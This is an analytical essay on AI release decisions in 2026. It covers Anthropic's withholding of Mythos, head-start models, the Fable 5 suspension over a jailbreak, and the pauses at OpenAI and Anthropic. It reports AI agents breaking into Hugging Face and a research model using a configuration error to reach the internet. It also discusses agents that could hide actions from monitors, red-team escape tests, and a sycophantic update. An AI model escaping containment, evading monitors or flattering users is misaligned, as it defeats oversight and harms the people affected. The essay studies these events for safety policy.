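Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it announced in April 2026 that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers, including some less committed to safety, to reach the same level soon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in.

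Anthropic gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took part. In May, Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* reported that a few dozen organizations were testing the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser before the public could use the model, roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that early access helped one capable defender, but a smaller organization might have lacked the staff to repair the same list of flaws.

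Access may not have been as limited as Anthropic intended. Tech Trenches claims that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, but gives no details.

Skeptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that some of them point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without leading to a catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic was delaying attackers less than it appeared to. But OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some attacks, and Anthropic's partners may already have fixed some of the flaws that attackers would have used.

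On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Mythos 5 has the same underlying model without Fable 5's restrictions, and Anthropic reserved it for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners. The June release therefore gave the public the model's general abilities while keeping most of its cyber abilities for defenders.

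In an October 21 reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The delay was one of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company.

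If Anthropic's market lead was six months, a four-month wait used up two-thirds of it. But its staff were already using the model, so the company could still benefit from it in its own research. The model was also expensive to run, which would have limited sales. Amodei had a reason to stress the sacrifice, since he was answering a critic. Even so, the delay probably cost Anthropic a good deal, because customers would have had no equally capable alternative for at least part of that time.

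Outside defenders had less than the full four months. Anthropic announced Glasswing in April, so most partners probably had about two months before Fable 5 came out.

### How long defenders need

Landolt and colleagues calculate how long defenders should have a new model before everyone else. In their game, a developer gives defenders a head start of up to 48 weeks, releases the model to everyone at once, or withholds it. One attacker and one defender then race over the same few software flaws.

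The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. With Mythos Preview, for example, the attacker has a 26% chance each week of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, compared with 14% with Opus 4.6. After the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying the patch.

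A step with a probability κ of success each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. For a single flaw, and leaving aside attackers who learn from the patch, the estimates of Landolt and colleagues give these average times:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
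| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender finishes first, on average, only when it alone has the better model. Giving both sides the better model speeds up the attacker more than the defender, partly because Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender barely better off.

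The developer chooses the length of the head start, W, to maximize:

developer's payoff = defender's welfare − c × W

Landolt and colleagues set c, the cost of withholding the model for another week, at 0.05, on a scale where one week of attacks on completely unpatched software does damage of 1. With two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, it is 12 weeks. When they randomly varied the success rates for four successive upgrades, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

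The finding that defenders should get access first is more reliable than the figure of 168 days. Outsiders don't know what a week's delay costs a developer, so Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range in which the choice isn't obvious. A higher cost shortens the head start. They estimated the success rates by asking five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, to interpret benchmark results. They acknowledge that their conversion from rounds of the game to days is approximate and hasn't been checked against any real release. They also assume that the defender can see everything the attacker does, and they leave out safeguards like those on Fable 5.

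The game also omits competition between developers. Its attackers use the older model until the developer releases the new one, but in practice they may get an equally good model from somebody else first.

### Whom withholding delays

In Commey's model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders can each obtain a substitute for a withheld model by stealing it, training another model on its answers, or waiting for a competitor to publish something similar. Attackers do so at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. The baseline rates are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 per year, which give waits of about 13 and 17 months.

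If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model therefore raises the group's expected capability at that date by:

q × e^(−λt)

where q measures how useful the model is to that group. After one year, with q = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders. Withholding the model holds the defenders back more, because the attackers are more likely to have found a substitute.

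This doesn't settle whether to release the model. Amateur attackers would have little chance of getting a similar one any other way, so a release would give them almost the full value of q. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defense.

Commey compares four policies, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions about matters such as the amount of amateur misuse and the speed at which defenders work:

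| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
| Hosted or other controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them, because many amateurs won't. Controlled access is the best option in 38.2% of combinations where the severity of amateur misuse is in the highest quarter of its range, but in only 2.5% where it is in the lowest. The speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes matters less. Controlled access is the best option in 25.3% of combinations when these attackers are slowest and 12.9% when they are fastest.

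Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the arguments and didn't estimate them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Controlled access is the best option in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, so no single event, such as a leak, helps both. The analysis leaves out the possibility that a selected user leaks the AI model.

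In Commey's baseline case, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, more than three times as long as the 24 weeks in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Commey doesn't recommend that length, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The gap between the two results is a good reason not to treat either as a schedule.

### How soon others catch up

A head start protects people only if defenders act before attackers get an equally capable model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The newer estimate relies partly on a few simulated networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence than its set of 70 narrower tasks.

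Withholding a model gives defenders no further advantage once anyone can download an equivalent. If that happens after five months, the last two weeks or so of the 24-week head start in *The Oracle's Gambit* might be wasted.

The Mythos case fits the institute's estimate, by which a comparable open-weight model would appear between August and November, counting from the April announcement. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a newer model in the Chinese series that Hugging Face had used, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

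Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender puts its protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly:

chance = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, and μ is the rate at which defenders finish. With Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, defenders take just under five months on average. The table takes the attacker's average wait from the two ends of the institute's range and from Commey's baseline.

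| Head start | Attackers wait 4 months | Attackers wait 7 months | Attackers wait 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| 4 months | 38% | 45% | 50% |
| 6 months | 43% | 52% | 60% |
| 12 months | 45% | 58% | 70% |

When attackers need only four months, extending the head start from four months to a year raises the chance of success from 38% to 45%. Halving the time defenders need would raise it to 58% without any extension. A developer in this position should focus on helping defenders write, test and install repairs, for example by lending engineers to small software projects, and then release on time.

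The gap between release dates is only a rough guide to how long attackers wait. Commey points out that some need extra time to get a new model working. Kimi K3 is free to download, for instance, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it. Other attackers may steal a model before anyone publishes an equivalent. Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, since competitors can't train their own models on its answers.

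Once attackers have an open model, they may be able to run it very cheaply. The institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With DeepSeek, an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus, although a weaker model may need more attempts. But defenders still benefit from any repairs they made during the head start, because no later model can exploit a flaw that they have fixed everywhere.

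### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer that offers a hosted model counts on being able to withdraw it. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, the company received a US Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 9:59 p.m., requests to them returned an error.

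The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. CNN identified Amazon as the company that found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the problem was. The company had watched a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. If this account is right, the jailbreak added little danger. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government didn't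 publish its evidence.

The department allowed some American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary, the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what had changed in Fable 5's safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension made the model safer.

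The withdrawal disrupted customers who had done nothing wrong. Running sessions with Fable 5 ended in errors, although customers could start new ones with Opus 4.8. According to the Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), a British minister said the shutdown had affected customers in the UK and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Critics also argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

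Fable 5 service resumed with tighter limits. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until July 7, and for no more than half their weekly allowance. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that users were also annoyed by Anthropic's statement that the system would pass some programming and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8. In all, subscribers got about ten days of included access instead of the two weeks they had expected.

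Anthropic stopped the model in less than five hours, but it could not stop only the use that worried the government. A developer can prepare for this by building controls that switch off one feature, one region or one group of customers, and by checking customers' identities where the law may require it. It can also keep an older model running as a substitute, as Anthropic did.

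## Setting conditions in advance and ending a pause

A developer that releases a model in stages plans to stop if something goes wrong, so it should decide beforehand what would count as wrong. Since 2023, leading AI companies have published policies that try to do this. A policy that was easy to write when every model was well below its limits is much harder to follow once a model reaches them, because by then the developer has a nearly finished product, waiting customers and a close competitor.

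### Why early promises are hard to keep

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that crosses a danger threshold until a specific safeguard works. The promise makes customers, recruits and regulators trust the company more, a benefit the developer values at 10. The developer sees a one-in-five chance that a model will cross the threshold, in which case waiting for the safeguard would mean a loss of 30. The expected loss is 6, which is less than the benefit, so the developer makes the promise in good faith.

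Two years later, a model crosses the threshold. The developer has already received the benefit of 10, so that no longer affects its choice. It would lose 30 by keeping its promise and, say, 15 in lost trust by breaking it. The developer is now better off by 15 if it breaks the promise, even though it fully meant to keep it.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If people believed that the government would never build dams, they would settle elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government is better off protecting them, and people who foresee this build on the plain anyway. Similarly, outsiders who expect a developer to break its promise won't trust it more for making it, and the developer never gets the 10.

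The promise also tends to apply when breaking it is most profitable, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it valuable too. Suppose that one model in five crosses the threshold, and that holding it back would cost 30, while holding back any of the others would cost 5. The average is 10, so a developer that uses the average to estimate the cost of keeping its promise will expect a third of the cost it faces when the promise applies.

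A penalty of more than 30 for breaking the promise would solve the problem, but so would reducing what the developer loses by keeping it. If the developer has an older, tested model ready that earns back 20 of the 30, it loses only 10 by keeping the promise. It would lose 15 by breaking it, so it would keep the promise without any new penalty.

A developer may also have a good reason to change a promise, such as discovering that the safeguard it promised to wait for doesn't work. But a developer in a hurry will give the same reason whether or not it is true. One solution is to apply a looser rule only to models whose training has not yet begun. The developer can then correct a bad rule, but doing so won't help it release its current model any sooner.

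### What makes a commitment hold

The wording of a commitment largely determines how easily a developer can escape it. The examples in this table are invented.

| Part of the commitment | Easy to escape | Harder to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Release condition | The model is safe enough | Outside testers get past the safeguard in at most 2 of 1,000 attempts |
| Power to stop | The launch team reviews its own results | A named official outside the launch team can stop the release, and only the board can overrule that person |
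| Verification | The developer announces that the model passed | An outside evaluator sees the results and may publish a disagreement |
| Cost of breaking it | Some criticism | The developer loses a deposit or faces legal liability |
| Rule for resuming | When the developer feels confident | A named repair passes a named test |

A measurable condition prevents the developer from redefining "safe enough" under pressure, but the developer may start to optimize for the metric. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had good test scores in 2025, and only some expert testers felt that something was off. The developer therefore needs both a threshold and a person who can object even when the scores are good.

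That person's authority should belong to a post rather than to an individual, because a company that relies on one respected employee to object loses this protection if that employee leaves. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment work had all recently left. The rules also have to make the review compulsory. In its November account of its procedures, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review its decisions about whether protections are sufficient.

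OpenAI's rule for alarms during training is better designed because people who want to continue have to produce evidence that the alarm is false. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

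Suppose the teams can't settle 100 alarms in time, and five of them are real. Pausing every time causes 95 needless interruptions, while continuing lets five real violations go on. Pausing is the better rule if a real violation does more than 19 times the harm of a needless interruption. Developers can easily accept this rule when an interruption stops one training job for a few hours. They will be less willing to apply it to a product launch, where a needless halt does far more harm.

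A deposit can add to the cost of breaking a promise. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would forfeit a deposit of 20 if it released without the safeguard. It would then lose 35 in total by breaking its promise, compared with 30 by keeping it. An outside evaluator should decide whether the developer has met the condition, because a developer that judged itself could always declare the condition met and keep the money. The evaluator's test also has to be accurate, or the developer could lose its deposit for releasing a safe model.

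### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, was the earliest of the companies' public safety policies. It assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably, and in no more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if it became able to build them before it could meet the required safety procedures.

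The policy faced a fairly easy test in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes how the safety team warned Amodei shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was about to close a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release anyway, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay had a clear end because the team was trying to answer one question, but it was short, and the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the answer had required a delay of six months.

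Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In its 2023 policy, the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this promise was missing from the May 2025 version, which did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is getting close to the next level, and that these were still missing.

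The timing supports Anthropic's defense, since Anthropic changed the rule seven months before releasing a model to which it would have applied. How it announced the change is harder to defend. The main version history didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. A company loses little trust by dropping a promise if few people notice, so quiet revisions remove much of the penalty that makes a voluntary policy credible. The missing tests also mattered in practice, because without them a developer may not discover that a model has reached a dangerous level until after training it.

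Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made a much larger change. It dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development".

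This exception is defensible because a developer that stops alone when it has no lead may let a less careful company go first, and a narrow promise that the developer keeps is more useful than a broad one it abandons. But leads among American companies are so short that the exception could apply most of the time, depending on what counts as a significant lead. Outsiders also have to guess how large Anthropic thinks its lead is.

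Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused work voluntarily since the change, so the newsletter Transformer's headline about it, "The end of voluntary pauses", was too strong. But Anthropic's later decisions have been hard to predict from its policy. On August 14, 2026, according to Axios, it said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By late October it had decided to delay training its next one. Rivals and regulators can't plan around a delay that wasn't promised, even though it can reduce risk as much as a promised one.

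### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

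The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

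OpenAI's exception is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's, because it depends on a rival's public release rather than on an estimate of who is ahead. OpenAI also has to announce that it is using the exception. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival should prevent two companies bound by it from undercutting each other indefinitely.

But one careless company is enough to make the exception available. If each of four rivals had a 10% chance a year of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one did so within two years would be 57%. The promise to confirm that the risks have changed may also be hard to keep. In November 2026, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

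In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 18 it had decided it needed something broader, because the summer's incidents had happened during testing, and its most intensive monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. It promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. In November it announced that it now used safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tightening rules after a failure is easier to trust than loosening them just before a launch, but OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face better by making these changes earlier.

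On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and said OpenAI would publish its own progress on this measure. A published number would make it harder for a developer to deny that it had reached a limit. However, training can make an agent much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become dangerous without reaching a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and to base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the model's behavior.

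According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also argued that common standards would stop faster competitors from gaining an advantage over careful ones. In the earlier example, such standards would reduce the 30 that a developer loses by keeping its promise.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI began its first pause in July, immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately. Some work resumed under new controls, and some had to wait for further changes.

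On August 7, while this was still going on, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported worrying results from recent tests of Astra. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability. The company began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training and tests.

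OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved, and restarted it on August 28.

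OpenAI paused only part of its work and said it "did not halt all research". Much of Astra's training and testing stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first, which is a sensible order for ending any pause because that work can produce the evidence the developer needs before it restarts the rest.

OpenAI had earlier said that it couldn't rule the danger out, but by September 1 it had more evidence. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

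OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after the warning of August 7. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. It first gave access to a limited set of organizations and planned to add paying customers and outside programmers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers received the strongest cyber features. The release was consistent with the *Preparedness Framework*, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once its safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI wrote the standard, "sufficiently minimize," and judges whether a model meets it, so outsiders couldn't have worked out in August what Astra would need to pass.

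OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. On September 28, during that pause, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this decision to safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers. The company seems to have given such objections more weight than it did with the sycophantic update of 2025.

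### Why training resumed in October

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the second pause began. It had tightened security, cut training off from the live internet, and tested the repaired research environments by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents before it restarted.

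These grounds fit the reason for the pause. A model had escaped its restricted environment, so the company tested whether other models could escape too. Automated agents can try many routes in a few days, so 11 days is more likely to be enough here than for a problem that requires months of observation.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A model might still escape by a route that is harder to exploit, or by one that the monitors would notice. The second kind of route is acceptable only if people can respond before the model does any damage.

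Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that the repairs were sufficient before training restarted. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22. OpenAI described the restart publicly the next day, more than three weeks after it happened.

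The number of flaws found during a pause doesn't show whether the developer is ready to restart. Finding many could mean that the testers have caught nearly everything, or that there were many to find. The next round of testing, on the repaired system, is more informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious escape route remains after the repairs, and each round of testing has an 80% chance of finding it. If a round finds nothing, the chance that the route remains falls to about 17%. If a second round also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%.

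The developer can use these figures to decide when to stop testing. Suppose that an escape would do harm of 500, that finding the route would prevent all of it, and that the delay from each round does harm of 15. After one clean round, a second would prevent an expected harm of 0.17 × 0.8 × 500, or about 67, so the developer should continue. After two clean rounds, a third would prevent about 15, the same as the harm from the delay. But if the testers only repeat their old methods, they will tend to miss whatever they missed in the first round, and the chance of a hidden route will fall much less.

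OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra when training restarted. Better containment during training does little to stop a released model from exceeding its users' instructions, so the decision to release it needed different evidence from the decision to restart training. On November 18, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. If OpenAI published how often the model exceeded its instructions in tests and what rate would be acceptable, others could more easily tell whether it had kept to those standards.

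Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", though they did not put a figure on it. Axios quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing in August that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. If he was right, not pausing would also have lost the company money, which offsets part of the cost of the pauses.

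### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January to make time for security and alignment work. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

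Some press reports confused this delay with Anthropic's separate pause on releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was postponing a model's public release by six weeks. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei said the pause on releases would last until Anthropic could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. He did not say how long the pause would be.

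Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This rule is better than a fixed date alone because the company can't restart just by waiting six weeks. A minimum period also removes some of the temptation to rush the repairs. But Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. It could strengthen the rule by naming the evidence it needs, such as a failed attempt by outside experts to steal a model's weights from the new clusters.

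According to Tech Trenches, the company had listed a delay in its prospectus among the risks to shareholders before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The jump in the shares on November 30 is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, since those who had read the prospectus already knew about one. Some of that day's buying was also unrelated to Amodei's essay, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close and funds that follow those indexes had to buy it.

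Outsiders can't check the original start date, as Tech Trenches complained, but Anthropic could fix this for future delays. It has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. If it showed these evaluators its training schedule before each new model, they could later confirm that a run had started when the company said it would, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

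Whether six weeks is too short depends on the work. A hundred people can do about 12 years of one person's work in that time, which is enough to close many known security holes. It is probably not enough to solve open research problems, such as how to tell whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. The pace of development makes this harder. WPXI reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, halting all development for six weeks would have held back about as much progress as a twelve-week halt a year earlier, but safety staff would still have had only six weeks to work. Anthropic has not halted all development, so its delay holds back less progress.

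Tech Trenches also argues that the delay serves the company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, so the products it was selling arrived on time. Better protection against theft also guards its most valuable property. The delay can still be useful, since a stolen model could harm the public as well as Anthropic, and a company is more likely to complete work that benefits it. But because the delay serves Anthropic, it provides little evidence about what the company would do if safety required a real sacrifice. Holding back Mythos from general release for four months is better evidence, because it cost the company sales. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's record that it sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

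Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in research on more capable successors, but this rule has a similar weakness. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which work qualifies. Much research could be classified either way, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

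The rule slows research only by what the new model would have added. If researchers work 20% faster with the new model than with the old one, they lose a little over two days' progress during the 14 days. If the new model doubles their speed, they lose seven. The wait therefore slows research most when the new model would speed it up most, which is also when the danger and the temptation to shorten the wait are greatest. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Anthropic could test whether the 14 days are useful by recording how often it finds a problem during the wait that it would otherwise have found only after the model had begun helping to build its successor.

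### When a pause may end

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that a pause should last as long as a developer needs to meet reasonable safety standards, not for a fixed time. Before ending a pause, the people responsible should be able to answer these questions:

- Why did the pause begin, and what evidence shows that this problem is smaller now? Better security does not answer a concern about how a model behaves.
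- Did the developer write down the condition for resuming before it saw the latest results? If it changed the condition during the pause, who approved the change, and would they have approved it without a rival's launch?
- Has someone who did not make the repairs tested them on the version that will run, and did that person use any new methods?
- How many rounds of testing have passed without a new serious flaw?
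- Can an outside evaluator confirm the repairs before work resumes, or at least say publicly that it hasn't?
- Which work can restart first at low risk? Safety research and small training runs will usually come before the largest run, and internal use before release.
- What result would stop the work again, and who can order that without asking the launch team?
- If the developer can't resume yet, what will it learn in the next two weeks? If the answer is nothing, it should change its methods or cancel the model.

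A developer that can't answer the question about its reason for pausing should not resume just because the planned date has arrived. If it can answer all the questions, and the drawbacks of another round of tests would outweigh the harm the tests are likely to prevent, it should resume even if some staff would feel more comfortable waiting.

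## Setting deadlines and waiting periods as a regulator

A developer that sets its own conditions for a pause can also change them, which is one reason to put such conditions into law. Officials then have to choose dates, often before they are ready. They can write rules while they know little about the harm an AI system will do, or wait for better evidence while companies and their customers come to depend on the system.

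### Ruling early or late

David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act on limited evidence may impose useless measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared if AI improves suddenly.

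Whether to regulate now or wait depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year and would prevent harm of 40 a year if a suspected danger is real, which has a 20% chance. Conclusive evidence will arrive in two years. If the government could then stop the harm at once, it should wait, because two years of the rule would cost 20 and prevent an expected harm of only 16. But if companies would then need three more years to change their practices, imposing the rule now is better by 14. If the government also couldn't repeal a needless rule for another five years, imposing it now is worse by 26. An early rule is therefore easier to justify if it expires unless legislators renew it.

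Anthropic first supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that more detailed laws might have missed the real dangers in 2023 and 2024, because it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for governments to require testing and have the power to block releases. He also worried that governments were at least a year behind the technology. Disclosure was the cheapest rule for Anthropic to follow, but it also produces evidence that later rules need.

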